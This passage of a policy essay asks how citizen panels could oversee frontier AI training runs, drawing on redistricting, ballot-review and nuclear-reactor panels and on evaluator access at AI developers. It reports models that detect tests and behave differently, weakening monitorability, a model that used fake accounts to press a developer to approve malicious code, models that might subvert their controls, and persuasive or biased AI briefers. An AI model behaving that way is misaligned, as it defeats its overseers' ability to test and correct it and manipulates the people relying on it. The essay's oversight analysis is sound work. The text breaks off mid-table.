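A week later the commission held its only closed meeting. Adelson, who had not attended the hearing, called the public's comments on the law "woefully misleading". He was partly right, since drawing districts to reach 50% would also have meant sorting people by race. But he was judging a complaint about his own advice. In the same meeting he pleaded with the members not to talk about adding or subtracting Black or white people.

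The hearing had some effect. Rothhorn and Brittni Kellom, a member from Detroit, proposed reuniting some of the city's neighbourhoods, and Adelson accepted higher Black shares for that reason. The Black share rose above 50% in six House districts. The Senate districts hardly changed, and neither did the overall pattern in the seven House districts that the court later rejected. Members could depart from the target, but they did so only where their lawyer had agreed.

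### The last three weeks

The census data had arrived months late, so the commission began drawing maps in August with a constitutional deadline of 1 November. It missed that date and set its final vote for 28 December.

On 9 December Handley wrote to the lawyers and staff that she had found "a serious wrinkle" while preparing her report. The next day Pastula told the commission's outside lawyers that the percentages from September did not match what Handley was now saying, and that the lack of primary data was relevant. She suggested discussing how to tell the members before they voted. Rebecca Szetela, who had been chairing the commission, apparently heard about it from someone else. She accused Pastula of telling staff to keep the problem from the members until the week of the vote.

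Szetela then wrote to Handley directly. Handley replied that Black voters' preferred candidates won every general election in districts above 35%, but that "we simply do not know" what would happen in a primary where Black voters were united. This answered the question Orton had asked three months earlier.

The members received Handley's report on the day of the vote, probably an hour or two before the meeting. Szetela asked for changes. Eid, Pastula and the secretary of state's representative all said there was no time, and Adelson said the report raised no legal concern. The House map passed with 11 of 13 votes and the Senate map with nine. By then the deadline mattered more than the evidence, because Michigan needed some map before the 2022 elections. A keyholder panel would be in a better position if a run could not start without its signature, because it could wait.

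### The ruling and the defence

On 21 December 2023 three federal judges unanimously struck down seven House districts and six Senate districts. Judge Kethledge found that the commission had drawn all 13 mainly by race and that the Voting Rights Act did not justify this. The Supreme Court had never held that packing a district violated the relevant part of the Act. Whenever it had found that a map diluted minority votes, it had ordered a majority-minority district, whereas Adelson's advice had led to districts where Black voters were a minority. Kethledge also found that the commission had no adequate evidence that Black voters could win primaries in such districts.

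The commission denied ever having a fixed target. It said that many districts fell outside the 35 to 40% range, and that members had also weighed the interests of communities and the balance between the parties. Four members testified that race had not been the main factor. The argument about party balance has some force, because spreading Detroit's Democrats into the suburbs did make the maps fairer between the parties. But the members had hardly discussed party balance while drawing the first Detroit districts, and when they took it up in October, Adelson advised them to leave those districts alone. The transcripts, in which members congratulate each other on reaching the "sweet spot", are better evidence of their reasons than testimony given two years later.

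The commission's stronger reply was that 23 of 27 candidates preferred by Black voters won their 2022 Democratic primaries, and that Handley had examined more than 30 past primaries without finding a clear link between a district's Black share and the result. So the districts may have served Black voters better than the critics feared. In Senate District 8, however, white voters rejected the Black incumbent, Marshall Bullock, by 96% to 4%, and their preferred candidate won the primary. Even if every candidate preferred by Black voters had won, the commission would still have sorted voters by race, and its members could not have learned the likely primary results from a tool that covered only general elections.

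Judge Janet Neff agreed with the result but thought the main opinion was too harsh. She saw no ill intention in anyone and described both experts as highly respected. She quoted a commission member, Erin Wagner, who had testified that "we were 13 citizens that didn't know what we were doing" and that they had naturally relied on the people introduced to them as experts.

The transcripts show deference, even if it was reasonable, and are hard to read as agreement. The members kept saying that they disliked what they were doing, and gave their lawyers' advice as the reason for doing it.

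### New maps and different advice

In *Agee v. Benson*, the Supreme Court refused to pause the ruling in January 2024, and the commission dropped its appeal that May, according to Levitt. By then the commission had started again from a blank map. Its members voted to hide racial data wherever possible while they drew, and to send a draft to their voting-rights lawyer only once it was ready. That lawyer was now Mark Braden, who had helped defend the old maps in court. His analysis used primary results.

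The court also appointed its own experts, one to assess the commission's work and another to draw a substitute House map in case the new one failed. In March 2024 the judges approved the House map, which Kellom had begun. The U.S. District Court for the Western District of Michigan's *Opinion and Order* (2024) notes that 106 of the 174 people who spoke at the hearings had favoured it. The Black share rose from 44% to 58% in House District 7 but fell from 41% to 14% in House District 14. The number of majority-Black House districts in the Detroit area rose from six to eight.

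The commission, which still included Kellom and Eid, drew very different districts once its instructions changed. This is the closest the case comes to a reversal test, though a rough one, because the members were also obeying a court order and had better data.

Later Supreme Court decisions have not shown the original advice to be correct. A 2024 case from South Carolina dealt with how much evidence a challenger needs when all of it is circumstantial. The Michigan judges approved the new Senate map that July in a second *Opinion and Order* (2024). They said there that the South Carolina case did not affect their ruling, because they had relied on direct evidence of what the members intended.

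In April 2026 the Supreme Court went much further in Louisiana v. Callais, ruling six to three that Louisiana had violated the Constitution by creating a second majority-Black congressional district. Bomboy (2026), in *The Supreme Court's Callais decision sets new framework for racial gerrymandering*, writes that the decision narrowed states' ability to use race as a determining factor. NPR's *Supreme Court calls Louisiana's House map an 'unconstitutional racial gerrymander'* (2026) describes the Voting Rights Act as all but gutted. A commission that followed Adelson's advice today would probably find its maps even harder to defend. But Detroiters would also find it harder to demand majority-Black districts under the Act, so Callais does not simply prove the commission's critics right.

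### Why anyone found out

The judges could identify the error because they could read what everybody had said, including Becker's warning and Orton's unanswered question, and could see that the software had passed each district. The commission had also recorded its closed meeting, and Michigan's Supreme Court ordered the recording's release. Short minutes would probably have recorded only that the members had considered the Voting Rights Act and approved the maps.

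Neff pointed out that legislators draw maps behind closed doors, so nobody will ever know whether race shaped Michigan's older districts. A body that records everything can therefore look worse than one that records nothing, even if it behaves better. The Michigan case shows how dependence on advisers can develop, but a single case can't show how often this happens or whether elected politicians do any better.

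The commissioners had all applied for the job, so they may have been more confident than keyholders invited at random. If so, keyholders might defer even more. The commissioners' central question was legal, and a lawyer who warns of a lawsuit is hard to overrule. Keyholders would face more technical uncertainty, but they would have less reason to defer on questions of value.

Keyholders could keep a full transcript too, although parts of it might have to stay secret for a time to protect a developer's technology. The transcript would be less of a safeguard for them than it was in Michigan, where the state held its 2022 elections in unconstitutional districts but had a new House map in time for 2024. If a panel discovered two years after approving a run that its advisers had misread a test, copies of the model might already be beyond anyone's control.

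## Evidence and AI tools that come from the developer

Michigan's lawyers overlooked public election results, but advisers to a keyholder panel would more often work from evidence that the developer had produced and could keep private. Even if the secretariat had no stake in Larch and called witnesses with no ties to the industry, it would still depend on the developer's account of a model that did not exist yet.

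### What outsiders could find out

A key decision turns on at least five things, some much easier for outsiders to check than others.

| What keyholders need to know | Who else could know it |
|---|---|
| How much computing power the run will use | Data-centre operators, chip suppliers and power companies, in part |
| What the model is for | Investors and customers, if the developer has told them |
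| What the model will be able to do | Nobody directly, though evaluators can test earlier and smaller models |
| What safeguards the developer has | Evaluators and security testers whom the developer lets in |
| Who will control the model | Company registers and business partners on paper, but only insiders in practice |

A developer's claims about computing power are the easiest to check, although a developer that owns its data centres has fewer suppliers who could contradict it. The model's purpose is harder to check, since a developer could sincerely plan a model for drug research and sell it to an army a year later. A company register shows who owns the developer, but not how many of its engineers could copy the finished model.

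The developer doesn't know for certain what the model will be able to do either. It forecasts the model's abilities from smaller models and has the data behind the forecast. Keyholders could track the developer's forecasts from one application to the next, as they could with witnesses' forecasts.

### Two reviews of one risk report

Outsiders can't learn much about a developer's safeguards unless the developer gives them access. METR, a Californian nonprofit that tests frontier models, has published detailed accounts of what it could and could not learn with such access. It reviewed two parts of Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026), in which the company assessed the dangers of its models as of July.

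One review concerned misalignment, in which a model pursues aims its developer did not intend. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) relied only on the internal version of the report, which contained material missing from the public one. Anthropic could have vetoed the review or cut any part of it, but did neither.

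The reviewers' best guess was that Anthropic was right to call the risk of catastrophe low, mainly because the models were not capable enough to do such harm, rather than because the safeguards or alignment training worked. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that the methods behind the assessment would detect a higher risk. A reviewer who reads only the company's report can find flaws in its argument but not problems the company never looked for. Keyholders would also be voting on a model more capable than the last, so an argument based on the limits of existing models would be the first to stop applying.

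The internal version included examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public version. These led the reviewers to think that one safeguard, Anthropic's monitoring of its models, was weaker than the public evidence suggested. A witness who had read only the public version might have told a panel, in good faith, that the monitoring was fairly good.

The other review was about using AI to automate AI research, and this time METR had a private version of the report and extensive internal data. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risk was low but found it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. A companion study, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), examined how much AI was speeding up the company's research.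 Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative for its conclusions about risk, saying that this evidence could help other developers move faster. METR could still publish its main conclusions and disclose that the evidence was missing.

The review based on less access was published in full, while the public version of the study based on more access omitted most of its best evidence. Giving evaluators more access helps them learn more of what the developer knows, but it can also increase how much they know that everyone else doesn't.

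The public version of the August report was less precise than the private one. It described the speed-up from AI as "not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version gave a central estimate just below two and added that the true figure could plausibly be higher. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the private indicators. The public wording was accurate, but it would have been just as accurate for a figure of 1.3. Keyholders who had decided to pause a run at a speed-up of two would want to know how close the figure was to that threshold.

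People without expertise can spot some errors if they have the raw material. In an earlier review, of a February report, METR (2026) found that Anthropic had counted a missing answer in a staff survey as a "no". Any keyholder could have noticed this from the survey forms, but nobody could have from the summary. METR agreed that the risk in question was very low, but only because of other evidence, including its own tests. It would probably have disagreed based only on what the report presented.

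### The terms on which evaluators work

Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced in October that a METR team would get employee-like access. The team's six members work in Anthropic's offices on company equipment. Anthropic gave up its veto over their reports, but it can still require redactions of certain sensitive findings, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Anthropic's other evaluators get less access and weaker rights to publish.

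OpenAI followed in November. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* names METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire, each with an agreed scope. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) and Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* give the most detail about the conditions.

| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo Research at OpenAI | Transluce at OpenAI |
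|---|---|---|---|
| Access | Employee-like, for six people | Agreed areas, for six people over four months | Selected models and tests, for six weeks |
| Publication | No company veto | Two public reports | One public report, with nothing on internal-only models |
| Redaction | Narrow, for sensitive information | Confidential information, but not just because a finding is unfavourable | Intellectual property and other non-public information |
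| Disclosing the effect of redactions | Allowed | Allowed | Allowed |

In September, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised outside evaluators "employee-like access". Critics told NPR (*OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026) that the programme falls well short of that, because no assessor can read the company's internal messages and Apollo's staff can speak freely only with employees OpenAI has approved. OpenAI replied that there are no standards yet for this kind of work, that assessors can ask to speak to other employees, and that it expects to deepen the arrangements. Transluce itself says its access is not comparable to an employee's.

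The ban on publishing results about internal-only models would matter most to keyholders, because an application to continue training always concerns an unreleased model. Transluce will give its complete findings to a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. A law could require that such findings go to the keyholders, or to readers working for them, instead.

Evaluators also find it hard to pass on what employees say in conversation. Under the terms quoted in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026), Apollo can publish what it hears only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo may report the refusal, which is useful because a panel could then ask OpenAI why.

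OpenAI can ask its assessors to delay publication. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test*, reports that the company's principles call for time to fix problems first. A delay is sensible when a report describes a security hole that somebody could exploit. But a panel meeting over four weekends could vote before the delay ended, so keyholders would need to see the findings privately before voting.

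All these arrangements are voluntary, and a company can decline to invite evaluators back, which gives them a reason to be lenient. Transluce has this reason even though it takes no payment from OpenAI. METR's blunt October verdict suggests that the risk of losing access has not stopped METR from speaking frankly. Compulsory access would still be safer, particularly for an evaluator with fewer other companies to evaluate.

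### Models that suspect a test

Full access would not settle how to interpret the results. Larch's evaluator could see all its trials and still couldn't tell mistakes from concealment. Developers can also train models on tasks that resemble the tests. METR researcher Ajeya Cotra points out in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026) that it is then hard to tell whether a good score reflects safer aims or practice at the test.

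Models increasingly suspect that they are being tested. In December 2026 the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests models before release, reported in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* that in 96% of cases a pre-release version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 had considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation. The accompanying technical report, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026), found that many of the properties that let people catch a misbehaving model are weakening, some faster than the institute had expected.

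In the worst case, an unsafe model never misbehaves when it suspects a test. Suppose that it misbehaves in one trial in ten when it suspects nothing, and that a safe model never misbehaves. Suppose also that the keyholders start out 60% sure that a model is safe and want to be 90% sure before they sign. If the model never suspects a test, they need 18 clean trials. If it suspects one 96% of the time, an unsafe model misbehaves in only one trial in 250, and they need about 450 clean trials. A real model that suspects a test may behave the same way regardless, but the keyholders cannot tell from clean results whether theirs does.

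Experts who agree on test results can still disagree about what explains them. During one of the institute's tests, an earlier model, Claude Mythos 5, used fake accounts to press a real software developer to approve malicious code. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic and the institute both found it the most aggressive model tested, but disagreed about whether newer models behaved better because of improved training or because they were aware of being tested. Only improved training would give a panel a reason to approve the next model.

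Keyholders could ask how often the model's written reasoning mentioned being tested, and whether the model behaved differently in those cases. Any competent evaluator should be able to answer, though a model might detect a test without mentioning it in its reasoning.

### When nobody else may look

Keyholders who read the Larch annex under a duty of secrecy could not show it to an engineer they trusted for a second opinion. They would also find no criticism of it online, because the critics would not have seen it. In Michigan, more than 200 people could tell the commission what was wrong with its maps because the drafts were public. Secrecy would deprive a panel of that kind of help just when it was most uncertain. Judges who hear secret evidence from only one side have a similar problem.

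Developers often have real secrets to protect, since a description of how a model was trained could help a competitor and a description of its weaknesses could help an attacker. A panel might therefore rely on cleared readers, specialists from outside the developer with permission to see everything, to tell it whether they accept the developer's account. These readers could also ask the developer for more information. For an earlier review of Anthropic, METR (2026) saw five passages missing from the public report and got answers to more than two dozen questions.

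But if the cleared readers also keep their reasons secret, the keyholders can judge them only by their qualifications, interests and past record. The panel would then defer to the readers instead of the developer, which is an improvement only if the readers are competent and independent. Cotra argues that evaluators should publish as much of their evidence as possible, partly so that other scientists can tell which evaluators are rigorous and which are too friendly. Other scientists can't make that judgment about a cleared reader who publishes nothing.

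Outside specialists can check the reasoning in a public summary, but not what the summary leaves out. Some omissions matter more than others. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) covered Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, and the companies decided which private information METR could disclose. METR could still state that, apart from exceptions it pointed out, nothing redacted was important to its conclusions. Keyholders can rely on a summary much more when it includes such a statement. If the evaluator cannot make one, they at least know that something is missing.

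A panel could learn a little more by asking each cleared reader whether anything in the withheld material would give a careful person a reason to refuse. A yes or no answer would reveal almost nothing about the developer's technology. If a reader said yes, keyholders could refuse to sign until the developer agreed to show them the material.

### AI assistants as briefers

Anthropic's August report includes a section in which Claude, the company's own model, reviews its assessment of misalignment risk. Such a reviewer would be useful to keyholders. An assistant could have read all 450 pages of the Larch papers and answered each member's questions in private, in plain language and for as long as they liked, whereas the secretariat had time to put only ten of the panel's cards to the witnesses. If the assistant had been given the evaluator's report and not just the briefing, a member who asked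 about the false reports could have learned that the evaluator suspected concealment.

An AI assistant could also check figures. The developer recorded 11 false reports in 400 trials, or 2.75%, while the evaluator found four in 100. The assistant could explain to a keyholder who might suspect the developer of undercounting that the gap is only weak evidence of it, because at a true rate of 2.75%, 100 fresh trials would produce four or more false reports about 30% of the time.

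An AI assistant might give keyholders part of the second opinion that secrecy would otherwise prevent them from getting. A copy running on an isolated computer could read the confidential annex without passing it to anyone, and the secretariat could erase the copy after the vote.

An AI tool that explains issues well to keyholders is also dangerously well placed to persuade them. In *The levers of political persuasion with conversational artificial intelligence*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) tested 19 models on nearly 77,000 people and 707 political issues. The most persuasive setup moved opinions by about 16 points on a 100-point scale. Additional training for persuasion raised a model's effect by up to 51%, and instructions on how to persuade raised it by up to 27%. Personalising the arguments and using larger models made less difference. The models persuaded mostly by supplying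 a lot of information, and the methods that made them more persuasive also made their claims less accurate. A keyholder would find this hard to notice, because an answer full of facts seems to be helping them understand the question.

The persuasive effects are smaller when people's views are firmer. In *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues* (2025), Lin, Czarnek and colleagues had models argue for candidates in real elections. Before the 2024 American presidential election, a model arguing for Kamala Harris moved likely Trump voters about 4 points towards her on a 100-point scale. In Canada and Poland, similar conversations moved opposition voters by about 10 points. Most keyholders would arrive without a settled opinion on training runs, so the larger figures may be a better guide to how much a model could sway them.

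Both experiments used models instructed to persuade, whereas a panel would ask its assistant to inform. *Biased LLMs can Influence Political Decision-Making* (Fisher, Feng and colleagues, 2025) is closer to the panel's situation. Participants freely consulted a model while they formed opinions and divided a city budget, without knowing whether the researchers had given it a political slant. Their choices moved towards the model's slant, even when it ran against their own politics. People who knew more about AI seemed somewhat less affected, but the link was weak.

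These were short conversations, and keyholders would also hear witnesses and one another. But if all 60 consulted the same assistant, they would all get the same slant.

### An assistant built by the applicant

If the developer supplied the assistant, it would be briefing the keyholders on its own application. It would control the assistant's training and could give the assistant instructions that the keyholders never saw. Even if nobody intended a bias, a model trained on the developer's own safety documents might describe the developer's arguments more fluently than the objections.

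The model might also have aims of its own that bear on the decision. Apollo will investigate at OpenAI whether models try to subvert the controls on themselves or on their successors. If Larch's predecessor did that, its advice on whether to train Larch would be unreliable.

A panel could test the assistant for favouritism by giving it the same application twice, once under the applicant's name and once under a rival's, and comparing the answers. The panel could also give it applications whose faults the panel already knew. But a model that recognised the test could answer fairly only while being tested. Test-awareness would therefore make Larch's assistant hard to assess, as it does Larch itself.

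The simplest rule is that the panel may not use an applicant's model for briefings on that applicant's run. But the best alternatives would often come from competitors, who might gain if the panel refused Larch, or might want it approved as a precedent for their own next application. Their models could be biased accordingly. Using several assistants from different makers would make a bias in any one of them easier to notice.

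It would help less with mistakes that all the assistants make. Suppose each of three assistants misses one serious flaw in five. If their misses were independent, all three would miss the same flaw only once in 125. But if half of each assistant's misses were flaws that none of them could detect, all three would miss about one in ten, and a fourth assistant would hardly lower that rate.

Real models share errors. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared more than 350 models. On one set of questions, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. The more accurate models made especially similar mistakes, even when they came from different companies.

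Agreement among three assistants should therefore reassure a panel much less than agreement among three engineers who had each run their own tests. Disagreement would be more useful. If one assistant described the false reports as routine and another described them as a reason to stop, the keyholders would know what to ask the witnesses without relying on the secretariat to choose the question.

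## Adversarial briefings

In an adversarial briefing, advocates with opposed positions each make their case to the keyholders and answer the other's. Each side has a motive to look for whatever the other would prefer to leave out, and courts rely on the same motive. An opponent of the Larch run would have had good reason to tell the keyholders about the evaluator's doubt, which the secretariat cut to save space.

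### How a briefing would run

The developer would choose its own advocates, but someone else, such as a court, an all-party committee or the keyholders, would have to choose the team that argues against the run. A weak or friendly opposing team would be worse than none, because it would make an approval look better tested than it was. Both teams would get the same time and papers, and the right to order the same number of new tests. For Larch, the papers would include the confidential annex and the evaluator's full report.

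Each team would write a short opening case and read the other's before the hearing. The engineers from both teams would then meet without the advocates and list which facts they agreed on, which they disputed and why. English civil courts can already order opposing experts to do this. The list for Larch might begin like this.

| Statement | Team for the run | Team against | What could settle it |
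|---|---|---|---|
| The evaluator found 4 false reports in 100 trials | Agrees | Agrees | Already settled |
| The model did not know that its reports were false | Probably true | Unproven | Reading the model's written reasoning in the failed trials |
| False reports will become rarer with more training | Likely | Unlikely on long tasks | Testing earlier versions on jobs that last for days |

At the hearing, both sides would present their cases and question each other's witnesses, and then the keyholders would question everyone. Each side would then answer the same written questions from the panel, and a coin toss would decide which side spoke last. The advocates would leave before the keyholders began to deliberate.

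### Why two advocates might reveal more than one adviser

In *Relying on the Information of Interested Parties* (1986), the economists Paul Milgrom and John Roberts studied advisers who may stay silent but can't lie, because the listener can check whatever they show her. A listener who treats every silence as bad news needs only one such adviser to reach the right decision. Two can protect even a trusting listener if, whenever she is about to make the wrong decision, at least one of them prefers the right one and can prove the facts that support it.

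This assumes that the advisers already have the facts. Mathias Dewatripont and Jean Tirole asked in *Advocates* (1999) who would find them. Suppose a panel will approve a run on standard conditions unless it learns of a good reason for looser or stricter ones. Searching for each kind of reason takes a month and succeeds 40% of the time, and if both turn up, they cancel out. An investigator who is paid a bonus for changing the outcome has a 40% chance of earning it after one search and a 48% chance after two (2 × 0.4 × 0.6). The second search raises her chance by only eight percentage points, so she may well skip it.

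If two advocates each earn a bonus when their own side prevails, a month's work raises each one's chance of earning it from zero to 24% (0.4 × 0.6). The bonus therefore needs to be only a third as large as the one that would get a single investigator to search both sides. If a search succeeds with probability *q*, the second search raises a single investigator's chance of a bonus by *q*(1 − 2*q*), while an advocate's search raises hers by *q*(1 − *q*). Once *q* reaches one half, no bonus of this kind will make a single investigator search both sides. The argument applies only if nobody can see how hard the investigator looked, because a panel that could see this could simply pay her for her time.

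A rival can also undo the selective testing that let a single briefer get 200 of 300 runs approved, 20 of them unsafe. Suppose the rival adds a test that proves ten of the 180 safe runs safe but gives no information about the others. Of the remaining 190 runs in the approved group, 170 are safe. That is 89%, just under the 90% that the keyholders require, so they would now approve only the ten. The developer would then want another test to get some of the others approved. The two sides would keep adding tests until the results showed exactly which runs are safe, and the panel would then approve those 180.

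Matthew Gentzkow and Emir Kamenica showed in *Competition in Persuasion* (2017) that this kind of competition can be relied on to help only if each adviser can add any test, whatever the others do. Otherwise, a second adviser may leave the listener no better informed, or even worse informed. This condition is hard to meet in a training run because the developer owns the models. An opposing team with only the developer's results could point out that nobody had tried Larch on a job lasting several days, but it could not show what would happen if somebody did.

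### Oregon's reviews of ballot measures

Oregon voters can pass laws directly, and since 2010 the Citizens' Initiative Review has examined some of the proposed laws before the vote. A panel of 20 to 24 voters spends several days on one measure and hears from advocates on both sides and from independent experts. The organisers choose the advocates and work with them to list possible witnesses, and the panel decides which witnesses to call. The panel then writes a page for the official pamphlet that the state sends to every voter, giving its main findings and the arguments on each side.

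One of the first panels considered Measure 73, which set long minimum sentences for repeat sex offenders and jail terms for repeat drunk drivers. On its page in the Citizens' Initiative Review's *CIR Statements 2010 2018* (2021), the panel put the cost at $238 million over ten years and warned that the measure's definition of explicit material included sexting, which supporters had little reason to advertise. Twenty-one of the 24 panelists opposed the measure, but Oregon's voters passed it with about 57% of the vote. The panel was clearly not swayed by the measure's popular title, though neutral witnesses may have contributed to that as much as the opposing advocates did.

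Advocates seem able to accept such a process even when they lose. In an earlier trial run, most of the panel opposed a measure to limit teaching in languages other than English, but the Source Weekly's *Building a Better Ballot* reports that both the measure's sponsor and the teachers' union that fought it endorsed the review. The legislature made the reviews permanent in 2011, after Gastil and Knobloch's *Evaluation Report to the Oregon State Legislature* (2010) had assessed the first two.

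Money has been a harder problem. Oregon Revised Statutes' *Section 250.139* (2019) requires the commission in charge to consider available funds when it chooses measures to review. The first four reviews lasted five days, but the organisers cut later ones to three and a half to save money. On a five-point scale, participants in the longer reviews said their opinions had moved by an average of 1.42 points, compared with 1.12 in the shorter ones. This is only weak evidence that people need time to use what two opposed teams tell them, because the topics differed and most participants reported their earlier opinions from memory after the review.

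### South Korea's two reactors

In 2017, South Korea gave much more power to a citizen panel briefed by both sides. President Moon Jae-in had promised to abandon two nuclear reactors, Shin-Gori 5 and 6 (also spelled Shin-Kori), but builders had already finished 29% of the work. Moon suspended construction, asked the panel to decide, and promised to follow its decision "no matter what" (Jung 2017, *Shin-Kori reactor construction gets go-ahead*). The state-run operator and its partners had spent 1.6 trillion won ($1.4 billion) by then, and the three-month pause cost about 100 billion more. Keyholders asked to stop a training run halfway would face a similar choice.

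Participedia, an online collection of case studies, describes the procedure. A nine-member committee ran it and had each side write a chapter of a 70-page sourcebook. The committee reversed the order of the two chapters in a random half of the copies. Each side also recorded five lectures. In October, 471 citizens met for three days and went through four rounds of presentations, discussion in groups of nine or ten, and questions. Each group could ask each side one question per round. The speakers had two minutes to answer, two to rebut the other side's answer and one to reply to the rebuttal.

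When the three days began, 44.7% of the citizens wanted to resume construction, 30.7% wanted to stop it and 24.6% were undecided. By the end, 57.2% wanted to resume, 39.4% wanted to stop and 3.3% were undecided. In the final vote, 59.5% chose to resume. *The Effects and Antecedents of Perceived Fairness in the Deliberative Process* (2021) includes head counts that show who changed position.

| View on the first day | Stop, at the end | Resume, at the end | Unsure, at the end |
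|---|---|---|---|
| Stop (153 people) | 147 | 3 | 3 |
| Resume (209) | 8 | 198 | 3 |
| Undecided (109) | 36 | 64 | 9 |

Only 11 of the 362 people who arrived with an opinion changed sides, most of them towards stopping construction. Nearly all of the shift came from the 109 undecided members, who split almost two to one for construction. Members had already studied the sourcebook and lectures for weeks, so the table doesn't show any earlier changes. Most keyholders would know less about training runs than South Koreans knew about nuclear power, so they might behave more like the undecided members than like those who arrived with an opinion.

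The panel agreed with each side in part. It voted to finish the reactors, but 53.2% of its members also wanted the country to reduce its use of nuclear power, and only 9.7% wanted to expand it. Isozaki (2018), in *Policy Shift of Energy Policy and the 'Public Opinion' in South Korea*, suggests that members wanted less nuclear power but thought the country could not replace it quickly. That would be a considered judgment, but people who can't tell which of two experts is right may also choose a position between them.

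The two sides fought over speakers and materials almost until the vote. On 20 September, at the anti-construction side's request, the committee asked two ministries to stop state-funded institutes and the reactors' operator from working for the pro-construction side. The pro-construction delegation objected in *국민과 시민참여단의 알 권리를 보장하라* (2017), a statement demanding that the public's right to know be protected. The delegation said that nearly all of its experts worked for such bodies, and that several debates and a lecture recording could not go ahead without them. It also complained that its opponents had rewritten nearly half of their chapter after seeing the delegation's.

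Letting public institutes campaign for one side would have given it a large advantage, but excluding them would have silenced most of the people who knew how the reactors worked. A keyholder panel would face the same problem with a developer's engineers. It could let them testify about facts, make the developer pay for its own advocacy, and give the opposing team money to hire people of similar skill.

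The sourcebook caused another dispute. The pro-construction side raised 19 objections to its opponents' chapter. According to the Korean Nuclear Society's *원칙과 공정성을 지키지 못한 시민참여단 숙의자료 유감* (2017), a press release attacking the finished book, the opponents accepted two, added notes on five and left twelve statements unchanged. The society was hardly neutral. For example, it dismissed testimony from Svetlana Alexievich's book on Chernobyl as fiction, although the book is based on interviews. According to Participedia, a panel of nuclear experts checked all the numerical claims in the sourcebook but none of the other arguments.

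Some of the disputed numbers rested on different assumptions, so checking them was not enough. The anti-construction side said it would take more than 22 hours to evacuate the area around the plant, based on a simulation in which all 1.7 million people within 20 kilometres left by car with no traffic control. The operator's figure of five and a half hours covered 158,000 people in a smaller area, with buses, trains and traffic control. The citizens would have learned more from seeing both sets of assumptions side by side than from having either number deleted. Other disputes could have been settled with a document. The Korean Nuclear Society (2017) also complained that a lecture had overstated a payment to the American engineering company Bechtel a hundredfold, which could have been checked against the contract or the accounts.

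The side that spoke last may have influenced some survey answers. In the final survey, many participants said the government should compensate or protect people living near the reactors, a subject that had hardly come up before. *Compensation to Local Residents* (Kim and Yim, 2018) traced this to the anti-construction side's closing presentation, which described residents asking to be moved away from another plant. But the survey also asked what the government should do if it cancelled the reactors, and compensation is a natural answer. The anti-construction side still lost the vote. A keyholder panel could reduce the risk by requiring both sides to submit their closing answers in writing, with no new claims.

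Participants rated the fairness of the process at 5.65 out of 7, on average. Many still wanted more time to talk, because groups of nine or ten people had only an hour and spent much of it agreeing on their group's question. Some supporters of Moon's energy policy thought the process addressed the wrong question, and one of them made that complaint in the title of The Dissolve's *Nuclear Twins Born Out of a Wrong Question*. Two teams arguing over whether to finish a pair of reactors have no particular reason to ask whether they should be debating something else.

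### Better judgment or more doubt

A panel that hears two experts disagree may become better at spotting weak evidence, or it may just trust experts less. Only the first is clearly an improvement. Suppose a panel that hears one expert accepts 80 of every 100 sound safety cases and 60 of every 100 unsound ones. After hearing an opposing expert as well, it might accept 80 and 30 if it gets better at spotting weak evidence, or 50 and 30 if it only becomes more suspicious. Both panels accept the same number of unsound cases, but the suspicious one rejects 30 more sound ones.

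The Association for Psychological Science's *Making Science Clear in Court* describes research on this problem by Margaret Bull Kovera and her colleagues, who used mock jurors. In one experiment, the jurors read a criminal trial transcript in which a defence expert relied on either sound or flawed research. Some also read testimony from a prosecution expert, who in one version criticised the defence expert's methods. Adding the prosecution expert made jurors more sceptical of all the expert testimony. They also convicted more often, whether the defence's research was sound or flawed and whether or not the prosecution expert discussed its methods.

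Experts sometimes tell jurors what makes an eyewitness reliable, such as good light or a long look at the suspect. *An Examination of the Causes and Solutions to Eyewitness Error* cites a review of 12 early experiments on this testimony. It made jurors more sceptical of eyewitnesses in ten of them, but it made jurors better at telling reliable eyewitnesses from unreliable ones in only two of the eight that could measure this.

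Lay people did better when they heard a specific criticism and then discussed it. *Individual versus group decision making* reports that cross-examination exposing a weak study's flaws helped mock jurors tell it from a strong one, partly by making their deliberations more productive. Several earlier experiments had people decide alone, which may explain some of the failures. Keyholders would deliberate at length, so this result probably fits them better. It suggests using cross-questioning to expose the flaws in a particular test, then giving keyholders time to work out how much those flaws matter.

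### Two debaters or one adviser

AI researchers have compared two opposed advisers with a single one because they want ways to supervise models that know more than their supervisors. In a common version of the experiment, a judge chooses between two answers to a question about a story the judge hasn't read. Two debaters who have read it argue for different answers and can quote passages, which software checks against the text. In the comparison condition, called consultancy, the judge questions a single adviser, who argues for the wrong answer half the time.

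*Two-Turn Debate Doesn't Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions* (Parrish et al., 2022) found that short written arguments for both answers did not make people more accurate. Longer debates between humans, in which the judge could ask questions, worked better in *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (Michael et al., 2023). *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan et al., 2024) used language models as debaters, and both people and weaker models as judges.

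| Experiment | No help | One adviser | Two debaters |
|---|---|---|---|
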